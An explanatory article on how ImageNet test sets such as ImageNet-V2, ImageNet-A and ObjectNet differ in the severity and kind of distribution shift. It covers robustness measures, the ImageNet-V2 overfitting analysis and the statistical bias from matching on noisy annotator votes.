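# How ImageNet test sets differ in the severity and kind of distribution shift, and what this means for measuring robustness

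## ImageNet, its test images and what counts as a distribution shift

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. In *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), a group at Princeton University presented an early version with 3.2 million images. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). For most of the 2010s, researchers usually measured progress in computer vision by classifiers' scores on one fixed part of the collection.

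Since 2019, researchers have built other test sets for ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers score lower on most of them, sometimes by a tenth and sometimes falling almost to zero. The size of the drop depends largely on how researchers found and chose the new images, so it helps to know first how the original ones were collected.

### How the images got in

The categories come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. For each category, Deng and colleagues sent the synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand results, so they added longer queries, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them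 more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

The researchers hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay, to sort the candidate images. Each worker saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the category and picked the images that contained the object, whatever else was in the scene. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues later rebuilt this task from the original instructions for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), with a grid of 48 images and a rule against drawings and paintings.

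Workers disagree more about whether an image shows a Burmese cat than about whether it shows a cat. The researchers therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category, and used those votes to estimate how confident they could be in a given tally. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83% confidence that it showed a Burmese cat. For the remaining images, they collected votes until the confidence passed a set threshold. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five labelling errors.

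A clean test set is not necessarily representative, though. Images entered ImageNet because a search engine returned them and several annotators agreed on what they showed. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting test images as mostly simple, clear close-ups, and worry that they are too easy to represent what a classifier would encounter elsewhere.

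### The 1,000 classes and top-1 accuracy

Most classifiers don't use all 21,841 categories. An annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of them, and its 2012 edition became the standard version of the dataset. No class may contain another, but some are very similar. For example, 120 are dog breeds. Other classes include African elephants, nails, valleys and iPods.

The 2012 edition has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret and limited how many times teams could submit. Anyone can score a model on the validation images, so most papers report that score instead. These images are the original validation set, and they are used as a test set would be in other fields.

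Each image carries exactly one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where an algorithm cannot determine which fruit to name. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate on this measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

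Work on robustness mostly uses the stricter top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess matches the single recorded label. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 96% on the original validation set with five guesses and 83% with one. For some of the remaining 17% of images, the model was plainly wrong, but for others it may have correctly named another object in the image.

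### What a held-out test set can promise

A held-out test set contains images that the model has not trained on. If these images are random draws from some process (in statistics, a "distribution"), the model's accuracy on them estimates its accuracy on everything else the process would produce. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

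The trouble is the condition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. For a different one, classical theory offers an inequality:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here f is the model, D is the original distribution, D′ is the new one, and d is a measure of the distance between them. If d is 0.4, a model with 80% accuracy on the original images could score anything from 40% to 100% on the new ones, which is a weak guarantee. Nobody has an exact description of either distribution from which to calculate d.

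Another reason for doubt is that a model can rely on backgrounds that the training and test images share. Cows tend to appear on green pasture, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a model may answer "cow" largely because of the grass. A test set gathered in the same way has the same grass in it, so this shortcut doesn't lower the score. For this reason, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet*, a test set with random backgrounds. In a passage that TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes, they suggest collecting training and test images separately, to avoid correlations that large models exploit easily and people do not notice.

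### Severity and kind

A distribution shift is a difference between the processes that produced the training data and the test data. By this definition, ImageNet already has a shift between its training and validation sets. Recht and colleagues report that the training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. Researchers still usually treat the validation set as the reference and measure how much worse a model does on other test sets.

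The Fréchet Inception Distance is one attempt to measure the gap between two sets of images directly. It compares statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from each set. Hendrycks and colleagues found a distance of 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test images, and about 50 between the validation images and their own test set, ImageNet-A. This is good evidence that ImageNet-A is different, but it doesn't show what is different about it or how much the difference lowers accuracy. The kind of difference and its effect on accuracy need separate terms.

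The severity of a shift is how much accuracy a stated model loses on the shifted set compared with original test images of the same classes. The model must be stated because two models can lose very different amounts on the same images, and the classes must match because some are much easier than others. A ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets about 76% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A covers only 200 classes, chosen so that confusing them would be a glaring mistake, and most classifiers reach 90% or more on ordinary images of those 200. Subtracting an ImageNet-A score from 76% would therefore understate the loss by about 14 points.

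The kind of shift is what differs between the two sets, such as how people annotated the images, how difficult the images are, or their background, viewpoint, artistic medium or pixel noise. A ten-point drop in accuracy from odd viewpoints is as severe as a ten-point drop from stricter annotators, but the two call for different remedies, and the second may not need one.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish natural from synthetic shifts, and most later work has kept this distinction. A natural shift uses only unmodified images, while a synthetic shift alters existing images by computer, for instance by adding noise or simulated fog. Synthetic shifts are convenient because the experimenter knows precisely what changed and can apply the change to any picture. "Natural" means only that nobody edited the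 pixels, so it also covers scanned paintings and photographs that someone picked for being hard.

### One dot per model

Most of the evidence in this field is presented in scatter plots. Researchers score many trained models on both the original test images and the shifted set, then plot each model as a dot, with its original accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. A model equally accurate on both would sit on the diagonal, and a dot's vertical distance below the diagonal is the severity of the shift for that model.

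The axes usually have a stretched scale, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and the last few points are the hardest to gain. Taori and colleagues use the logit, log(x / (1 − x)), and Miller and colleagues use the probit, a similar function based on the normal distribution. On the logit scale, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as long as the step from 50% to 55%.

On these axes, the dots tend to fall on a line. Miller and colleagues fitted a line to 219 ImageNet models scored on ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original data collection, and got an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean that every dot lies exactly on the line. The line sits below the diagonal. The inequality above does not guarantee a linear fit, since it would allow two models with equal original accuracy to differ widely in accuracy on the new test set.

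That regularity makes it possible to say what a model "should" score on a shifted set. The baseline trend, written β, is the curve that predicts shifted accuracy from original accuracy, fitted to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues used 78 of these, all trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no special attention to robustness. With a and b as the slope and offset of the fitted line, the trend is:

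logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues give an example with two hypothetical models to explain why they use a trend instead of ranking models by their accuracy on the shifted set.

| | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Model B is one percentage point more accurate than the other model on the shifted test set, but its accuracy drops almost three times as much from the original set. It leads on the shifted set because it was more accurate on the original one, and anyone ranking the models by shifted accuracy would mistake that for robustness.

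Effective robustness corrects for the head start. It is the model's accuracy on the shifted set minus what the baseline trend predicts from its original accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original images and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted ones. Say that the trend predicts 70% for a model that starts at 80%, and 82% for one that starts at 90%. Model A then has an effective robustness of +5 points and model B of −6. But if ordinary models at 80% typically score 75% on the shifted set, model A has an effective robustness of zero, and its small drop is nothing special. The size of the drop does not settle the matter without the trend.

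A high ρ can still be worthless. Imagine a model that scores 76% on the original images and 64% on the shifted ones, exactly on trend. Someone retrains it with a technique meant to make it robust, and it now scores 66% and 58%. If the trend predicts 53% for a model at 66%, effective robustness has gone from zero to +5 points, and yet the new model is worse on both sets. Relative robustness catches this. It is the change in shifted accuracy when the technique turns a model f into a model f′:

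τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the imagined case, τ is −6 points. Taori and colleagues consider a technique useful only if both ρ and τ are above zero, and few of the models they tested in 2020 met this condition.

The main weakness of this approach is that the baseline β depends on both the test images and which models count as ordinary, and rival definitions of effective robustness set it differently. Taori and colleagues also acknowledge that on other shifts the trend may take a different shape, or depend on a model's design as well as its accuracy.

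### The test sets

The main alternatives to the original validation set differ widely, including in the classes they cover and the source of their images. Some cover only part of ImageNet's class list. ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which about 113 overlap with ImageNet's, according to Codesota's *ObjectNet*, and an ImageNet classifier can only sensibly be tested on those. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions in 200 classes, according to *CAMEx* (2025). ImageNet-C consists of altered validation images rather than new photographs. According to *RobustART* (2021), it applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths, which makes 75 altered copies of each image.

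| Test set | Images | Classes | Source | How the makers chose or made the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr, from just after the original collection | Matched the share of workers who picked each image (its selection frequency) to that of the original images |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other sites | Kept photographs that a pair of ResNet-50s got wrong (adversarial filtering) |
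| ObjectNet | about 50,000 | 313, about 113 shared with ImageNet | New photographs by crowd workers | Randomised background, rotation and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | Selected renditions of ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | Sketches | Selected sketches of ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 versions | 1,000 | Original validation set | Added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions by computer |
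| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 main frames, plus neighbours | 30 broad classes | Video | Grouped neighbouring frames that look alike to people |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 main frames, plus neighbours | 24 broad classes | Video | Grouped neighbouring frames that look alike to people |

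## ImageNet-V2: repeating the original collection procedure

In 2018, Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, which gave them 10,000 new images in the same 1,000 classes. The cleanest check on ImageNet scores would have been a test set split off at random from the original collection and kept hidden for several years, but they knew of no such set. If their copy had been perfect, each classifier's scores on the old and new images would have been within about a point of each other. Nearly all of the 67 classifiers they tested scored between 10 and 14 points lower on the new images.

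ImageNet-V2 was designed to replicate the original validation set partly because that set's single main source and public labels made it easier to match. Researchers had also spent years comparing and adjusting their models on the validation set, so it was the part of ImageNet most likely to have become unreliable as a test.

### Collecting the candidates

For each class, Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms and downloaded up to 100 images. They needed ten per class and expected about a tenth of the results to be usable, as in the original project.

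Recht and colleagues used photographs from 11 July 2012, the day after the final release of ImageNet's 2012 data, to 11 July 2013. They avoided the years of the original photographs because ImageNet's makers might have already taken most of the good pictures from that period, and a new search could also have turned up near-copies of images already in ImageNet. Photographs change a little from year to year, so the later dates introduced a small shift. This is one reason the set has only 10,000 images, since a larger one would have needed a longer period.

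The researchers sorted Flickr's search results by upload date. Flickr can also sort by "relevance" or "interestingness", but those rankings may rely on classifiers trained on ImageNet, which would push the pictures they recognise to the top and make the test too easy. Sorting by date produced long runs of pictures from the same event, such as gymnasts on the horizontal bar at the 2012 Olympics. The researchers removed these repeats, along with near-copies of ImageNet images, by computing three measures of similarity and looking through the closest pairs.

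For classes with too few images, they added a word from the parent category to the query, then raised the limit to 200 images, then added a second year of photographs. If that wasn't enough, they joined compound words ("dialphone" for "dial phone") and finally picked new queries by hand, including translations. They collected 208,145 candidate images in total.

### Selection frequency

Many of the candidates were blurry, broke the rule against paintings or had nothing to do with the class, so Recht and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers sort them, as ImageNet's makers had done. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who selected it. If seven out of ten selected an image, its selection frequency is 0.7.

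Each grid of 48 images included at least six from the original validation set, three from the class in question and three from a closely related one. The researchers resized the new images so that the original ones would not stand out. Including the original images let them measure how often the same workers, doing the same task, selected those images.

They needed this yardstick because they could not copy the original cut-offs. ImageNet's makers required a certain level of agreement for each class, but their publications do not give the levels. Knowing the levels might not have been enough, because the Mechanical Turk workers of 2018 were different people from those of 2010 to 2012 and might have been stricter or more lenient.

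The original validation images had an average selection frequency of only 0.71, and the frequencies varied a lot between classes. For African elephants, they ran from 0.8 to 1.0. For "nail", meaning the metal fastener, they were much lower because workers often took the word to mean fingernails. Matching the overall average would have ignored these differences, so Recht and colleagues matched each class separately. They sorted the class's original images into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew ten new images in the same proportions. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that if 40% of the original goldfish images fall between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new ones should too. When a bin ran out of candidates, Recht and colleagues took images from the next higher bin, which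 makes the test slightly easier but affected only 0.8% of the images.

They then reviewed every image themselves, next to a random sample of original images from the same class. They removed wrong labels, drawings, very small objects and anything that looked out of place, drew replacements and repeated the review. At one stage, about half of the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, which are rarer in the original set, so they swapped some of them for live sharks. They needed 33 rounds before nothing was left to change.

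Some of these decisions were subjective, but reviewing did not cause the drop in accuracy; it raised accuracy by about four points. Recht and colleagues measured this by scoring the earlier rounds, all of which they had saved. They ran no models on any round until they had finished reviewing.

### Three test sets from one pool

The researchers also used simpler rules to draw two other test sets from the same candidate images. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, which gets 76.1% on the original images.

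| Version | Rule for picking ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points | 63.3% |
| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | 72.7% |
| TopImages | The images with the highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points | 78.1% |

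"ImageNet-V2" with no version specified nearly always means MatchedFrequency, the version closest to the original set in selection frequency. MatchedFrequency is also the default in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue.

Average accuracy varies by 14 points across the three versions. All three consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same classes from the same period, and on average more than 70% of workers selected the images in each. Someone building a test set could reasonably use any of the three selection rules. Yet the choice of rule affects a score about as much as the choice of network does. The convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested also span about 14 points, leaving out AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, and two small networks designed to match it. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, were the dominant kind of classifier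 at the time. A claim like "this model is 76% accurate on ImageNet classes" therefore depends heavily on how picky the annotators were. So do claims, based on one test set, that classifiers have passed human accuracy.

Models score about 20 points lower on the MatchedFrequency images that only 40% to 60% of workers selected than on the set as a whole, although the labels are still correct. The researchers could therefore have produced a much larger drop by choosing more such images.

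Workers selected Threshold0.7 images 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the original images, so the new images should be easier, yet models score three points lower on them. Either something besides selection frequency makes the new images harder, or the measured frequencies are inaccurate. Engstrom and colleagues later found that the frequencies are inaccurate, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate and matching on noisy estimates lets in harder images than intended.

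### What the models scored

The 67 models range from methods that predate deep learning to the best networks of 2018. On the original images their top-1 accuracy runs from 21.2% to 82.9%. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the convolutional networks:

acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. For ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 that scores 78.3% on the original images, the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. The measured score was 67.0%. The next table makes the same comparison for a few other models.

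| Model | Original images | ImageNet-V2 | Prediction of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| Fisher vectors, best version | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% |
| Fisher vectors, weakest version | 21.2% | 15.0% | 3.3% |

The order of the models hardly changes. None of the 67 models moves by more than five places. PNASNet drops from first place to third, but this means little because the top four models are within 0.1 points of each other on the new images. If one network is more accurate than another on the old images, it will usually be more accurate on the new ones too.

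With five guesses per image, the best model's accuracy falls from 96% on the original images to 90% on ImageNet-V2. The winner of the 2013 contest reached 89% on the original images and the 2014 winner reached 93%, so the drop is equal to roughly five years of progress.

Later work on larger collections of models has confirmed the linear trend. The main exceptions that Taori and colleagues found were a few models trained on far more data than ImageNet, which scored a percentage point or two above the trend. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored slightly below it, so more data did not always help.

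Model rankings stay the same even under a much larger change in the dataset. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in other respects, trained the main ImageNet architectures on it from scratch, and found that they ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. Consistent with the ImageNet-V2 results, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that rankings generally carry over from one dataset to another while accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets.

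### Why the dots form a line

The straight line fits poorly for the least accurate models. It predicts 3.3% for the weakest version of Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises hand-designed image features, but that version scores 15.0%. Any straight line on a percentage scale with a slope above 1 must eventually predict negative accuracies. On the probit scale, which stretches both ends of the range, a single line fits all 67 models.

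Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. In it, each image has a numerical difficulty τ and each classifier has a numerical skill s. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill exceeds difficulty by 1.

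Now suppose that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². To find the classifier's accuracy on the whole set, one has to average Φ(s − τ) over all the images. There is a shortcut. Let Z be a draw from the standard normal distribution, independent of τ. Then Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z is below s − τ, or in other words that Z + τ is below s. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, here with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. So the accuracy α is

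α = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Plotting accuracy on a probit scale means applying the inverse of Φ, which leaves only the part inside the brackets:

z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

Take two test sets, the original with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the new one with μ₂ and σ₂². A classifier has the same skill s on both. Solving the equation for s on the original set and putting the result into the equation for the new set gives

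z₂ = u · z₁ + v

where

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Skill has dropped out of the equation, so every classifier lies on the same line, however good it is and however it works inside.

The offset v depends on how much harder the new images are on average, and is negative if they are harder. The slope u depends on how widely difficulty varies in the new set relative to the original. If it varies equally in both, u is 1. If the new set has more very easy and very hard images, u is below 1, because even weak models classify the very easy ones correctly and even strong models miss the very hard ones, so extra skill raises the score less than it does on the original set.

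Suppose that the new images are harder on average but vary just as much, with u = 1 and v = −0.3. The drops then look like this:

| Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7% | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 38.2% | 11.8 points |
| 76% | 65.8% | 10.2 points |
| 90% | 83.7% | 6.3 points |

In this example, the test gets harder by the same amount for every model, but the best model loses only about half as many percentage points as the model at 50% accuracy. This difference comes from measuring in percentage points, since no model is more robust than another. Recht and colleagues, however, interpret the smaller drops of better models as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy.

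The real numbers are close to those in the example. A probit line through the weakest and strongest of the 67 models has u ≈ 0.93 and v ≈ −0.29. It predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152 and 44.4% for AlexNet, against measured scores of 67.0% and 44.0%. Under the probit model, these values of u and v mean that the new images are harder on average and vary slightly more in difficulty.

Recht and colleagues stress that this model is an illustration and should not be taken as the true explanation. Its strongest assumption is that one number describes a classifier's skill and another describes an image's difficulty. If some classifiers were unusually good with odd angles and others with poor lighting, a test set with more odd angles would favour the first group, and the dots would scatter. On ImageNet-V2 they barely scatter, which suggests that the new images are hard for all these networks in much the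 same way, but we can't tell from the model what makes them hard.

### Three possible sources of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test images and D the process that produced them, and let S′ and D′ be the new images and the process behind those. A classifier's accuracy on D is its average over all the images that the process could have produced. Then

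acc_S − acc_S′ = (acc_S − acc_D) + (acc_D − acc_D′) + (acc_D′ − acc_S′)

The two added terms, acc_D and acc_D′, cancel, so the equation is always true. It is useful because each bracketed difference has its own cause.

The last bracket, acc_D′ − acc_S′, is the generalisation gap. No model had seen the 10,000 new images before, so the gap comes only from random sampling. Even at a confidence level of 99.99%, it is at most two percentage points in either direction, which cannot account for a drop of twelve.

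The adaptivity gap, acc_S − acc_D, measures how much researchers have fitted their models to the specific images in the old test set. This can happen even if no one trains on those images. If a team tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best on the validation set, part of that score is luck that will not carry over to new images.

The distribution gap, acc_D − acc_D′, is the effect of a real difference between the two collection procedures. Recht and colleagues tried to make it as small as possible, but nobody can calculate it directly.

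So the drop comes from fitting to the old images, from a difference between the procedures, or from both. Results from a single model can't separate these two causes, which is why they tested 67 models.

### Have researchers overfitted to the old test images?

Recht and colleagues concluded that the ImageNet-V2 experiment showed little overfitting to the original validation set, though many people would first guess the opposite. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020), which presents an improved way of training image classifiers, even cites the experiment as showing significant overfitting.

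Luck alone would inflate scores only slightly. If a team tried 1,000 versions of a network that all had a true accuracy of 76%, the luckiest would score about 0.6 points too high on 50,000 images. Many rounds of tuning, each building on the last, could inflate scores by more than this, but the inflation should then grow over time. Later models descend from more rounds of tuning than earlier ones, so they should lose more accuracy on the new images. Each point gained on the old set would then bring less than a point on the new one, or in the extreme case nothing, so the line relating new accuracy to old would have a slope below 1.

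The measured slope is 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.19. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also argues that newer models do better than older models on the new images, even though the newer models had more time to adapt to the old images.

Recht and colleagues ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Training on it takes little compute, so researchers have probably tuned their models on it even more heavily than on ImageNet. The slope for CIFAR-10 is 1.69. The best model's accuracy falls only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the weakest model's falls from 83.3% to 67.9%.

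For ImageNet, the exact slope deserves less weight than Recht and colleagues give it. A uniformly harder test set produces a slope above 1 for models in this range anyway, and on the probit scale the slope is slightly below 1. (On CIFAR-10, a probit line through the weakest and strongest models still has a slope of about 1.04.) Engstrom and colleagues also find that the slope is no longer clearly above 1, even in percentage points, after they correct for noise in the selection frequencies. A small, growing amount of overfitting could therefore go undetected. But on either scale, the models that scored higher on the old images over six years also scored higher on images nobody had tuned on, in almost the same order and by similar amounts, which would not have happened if the gains had come mainly from overfitting.

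The slope argument cannot rule out overfitting that affects all models equally. Suppose the first rounds of tuning inflated every score by the same five points, and later work added nothing to this. All the dots would move down together, and the slope would stay the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require new images from exactly the original process.

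In one experiment from the ImageNet-V2 paper, researchers divided 250,000 training images into five groups of 50,000 and trained a ResNet-50 five times. Each time, they held out one group for testing and replaced it in the training set with the original validation images. If tuning had made the validation images artificially easy, the network should have done worse on the held-out groups. With five guesses per image, it scored between 92.55% and 92.62% on those groups, compared with 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. This is fairly strong evidence that tuning didn't uniformly inflate validation accuracy by several points. It isn't conclusive, because researchers also choose settings that work well on the training images, so those may be slightly too easy as well.

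Evidence from outside ImageNet supports the same conclusion. In *A metaanalysis of overfitting in machine learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), including all four makers of ImageNet-V2, studied more than one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Competitors there can check their progress against one test set repeatedly, but a separate set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The researchers conclude that substantial overfitting from reusing a test set is unlikely in ordinary practice. Because collecting new images may introduce a distribution shift, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, propose a statistical test for overfitting that uses only the original test set and altered copies of its images.

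Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why years of reusing the test set did so little harm. The first is that researchers may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed to protect competitions from overfitting by limiting what competitors learn from the test set. Researchers mostly use the test set to check whether a new model beats the best one so far, which reveals little about individual images. The second is that the models may be too similar to fit the test set's quirks. Researchers train nearly all of them with the same kind of algorithm on the same training images, and on CIFAR-10 many of the networks make the same mistakes. The experiment gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

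The distribution gap is therefore the likeliest source of most of the drop. The three versions of ImageNet-V2 show that changing the selection rule alone can move accuracy by more than twelve points. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people annotated the images. Some ImageNet classes overlap, such as "missile" and "projectile, missile", or "tusker" and "Indian elephant", so workers in 2018 could easily have drawn the boundaries differently from workers in 2010. Recht and colleagues also suggest that smaller objects, unusual poses and photo filters such as sepia may make some of the new images harder, but they did not test any of these.

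## Why accuracy falls on ImageNet-V2

Classifiers score lower on ImageNet-V2 mainly because its images are harder, but Recht and colleagues could only guess why. Later researchers traced much of the difficulty to how the team matched selection frequencies, and some of the drop to counting only one label per image as correct. Others tested trained people on ImageNet-V2 and the original test set and found almost no drop in their accuracy.

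### Matching on noisy votes

Recht's team matched the old and new images on selection frequencies measured with only about ten workers per image. Each measured frequency is an estimate of the image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. If 60% of all workers would select an image, at least eight in a group of ten will select it about one time in six.

Such errors make estimates too high about as often as too low, but they don't cancel out. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone who wants coins from pile B that match pile A flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads every time, as about one in a thousand will. In those flips, the chosen coins look identical to the coins in pile A. But they are still fair, so about half of their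 next ten flips will be tails, which rechecking the first ten can't reveal.

Many of the Flickr candidates for ImageNet-V2 showed the wrong thing or showed it badly, while the original images had already passed ImageNet's own filter. Suppose a candidate and an original image both get eight votes out of ten. The candidate comes from a pool with many weak images, so there is a fair chance that it is a weak image that got more votes than it usually would. The original comes from a pool of mostly strong images, so its true selection frequency is probably higher. Matching the two therefore makes the new test set harder than the old one.

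Engstrom's team also worked this out in a simple mathematical model. True selection frequencies in the model follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The candidates follow Beta(α, β), which has an average of α/(α+β), and the original images follow Beta(α+1, β), which has a higher average. If n workers vote on each image, the true selection frequencies in the new test set have the distribution

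p_v2 = n/(n+α+β) · p₁ + (α+β)/(n+α+β) · p_flickr

where p₁ is the distribution for the original images and p_flickr the one for the candidates. The new set is a mixture of the distribution that its makers wanted and the unfiltered search results.

With n = 10 workers per image and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, or about 71% and 29%. The original images have an average true frequency of 0.6 and the candidates 0.5, so the new set averages 0.571 instead of the intended 0.6. With 40 workers per image the average would be 0.591, and it would reach 0.6 only with an unlimited number of workers.

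The formula follows from how often each kind of candidate gets in. To turn the candidates' distribution into the original one, the makers would have to accept each image with a probability proportional to its true frequency s. But they see only its vote count k, and matching on votes amounts to accepting images in proportion to k + α. An image gets n·s votes on average, so its chance of getting in is proportional to n·s + α. In the example, an image that 90% of workers would select should get in nine times as often as one that 10% would select, but it gets in only (9 + 2)/(1 + 2) ≈ 3.7 times as often.

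### New votes and old votes

In the original measurements, the new images looked slightly easier than the old ones, with an average selection frequency of 0.73 against 0.71. But ImageNet-V2's creators had used the annotator votes behind these averages to choose the new images, so images with high selection frequencies by chance raised the new average. The average for the original images was unbiased because the creators had not used the votes to choose them.

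A fair comparison needs new votes, so Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at every ImageNet-V2 image and a subset of the original ones, with ten images from each set in every grid of 48. The workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the rate for the new images was 4.5 points lower, whereas it had previously been two points higher.

Both figures are well above those from 2018, probably because the new workers were more careful. Engstrom's team paid more and hired only people who had at least 95% of their earlier tasks approved. In a study they cite, 16.4% of Mechanical Turk workers who didn't meet this requirement reported having had a fatal heart attack, compared with 0.4% of those who did.

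To rule out a different crowd's tastes as the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the 2018 votes, using only five votes per image and keeping the rest as a check. The images they chose had an average frequency of 0.71 according to the votes used for matching, as intended, but only 0.69 according to the other votes. Using fewer votes also made the test set harder, increasing the drop in accuracy from about 12 points with ten votes per image to 14 with five.

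In their most convincing test, they removed every candidate that fewer than two of four held-out workers had selected, then matched as before. If matching worked properly, the quality of the candidate pool would not affect accuracy. But models scored about three points higher on the test set from the cleaner pool, even though the two test sets had nearly the same measured selection frequencies.

### How much the correction removes

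Showing that the bias exists is easier than measuring its effect on accuracy. For this, Engstrom's team estimated how well each model would do on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Their simplest method sorts the new images by the number of votes k that they received out of 40, and then weights each group by its share of the original images:

corrected accuracy = Σₖ (accuracy on new images with k votes) × (share of original images with k votes)

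This raises average accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 6.0 points, which cuts the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. However, 40 votes still give a noisy estimate, so the method repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale and corrects too little.

The jackknife, a standard statistical technique, estimates what the answer would be with unlimited votes. Suppose an estimate from n workers' votes is off by c/n, where c is unknown. Leaving out one worker changes the error to c/(n−1), a difference of c/(n(n−1)). Multiplying this difference by n−1 gives c/n, the error to remove. With this adjustment, the accuracy drop is 4.6 points.

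They also fitted a statistical model that treats an image's votes as random draws around an unknown true frequency. The model represents the true frequencies in each set as a mixture of three beta distributions, and a network's accuracy as a smooth curve that rises with true frequency. This method gives the lowest estimate of the remaining drop.

| Correction | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
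| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting by 40 votes per image | 5.7 points |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Fitted model of true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

In the fitted model, the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old also falls, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

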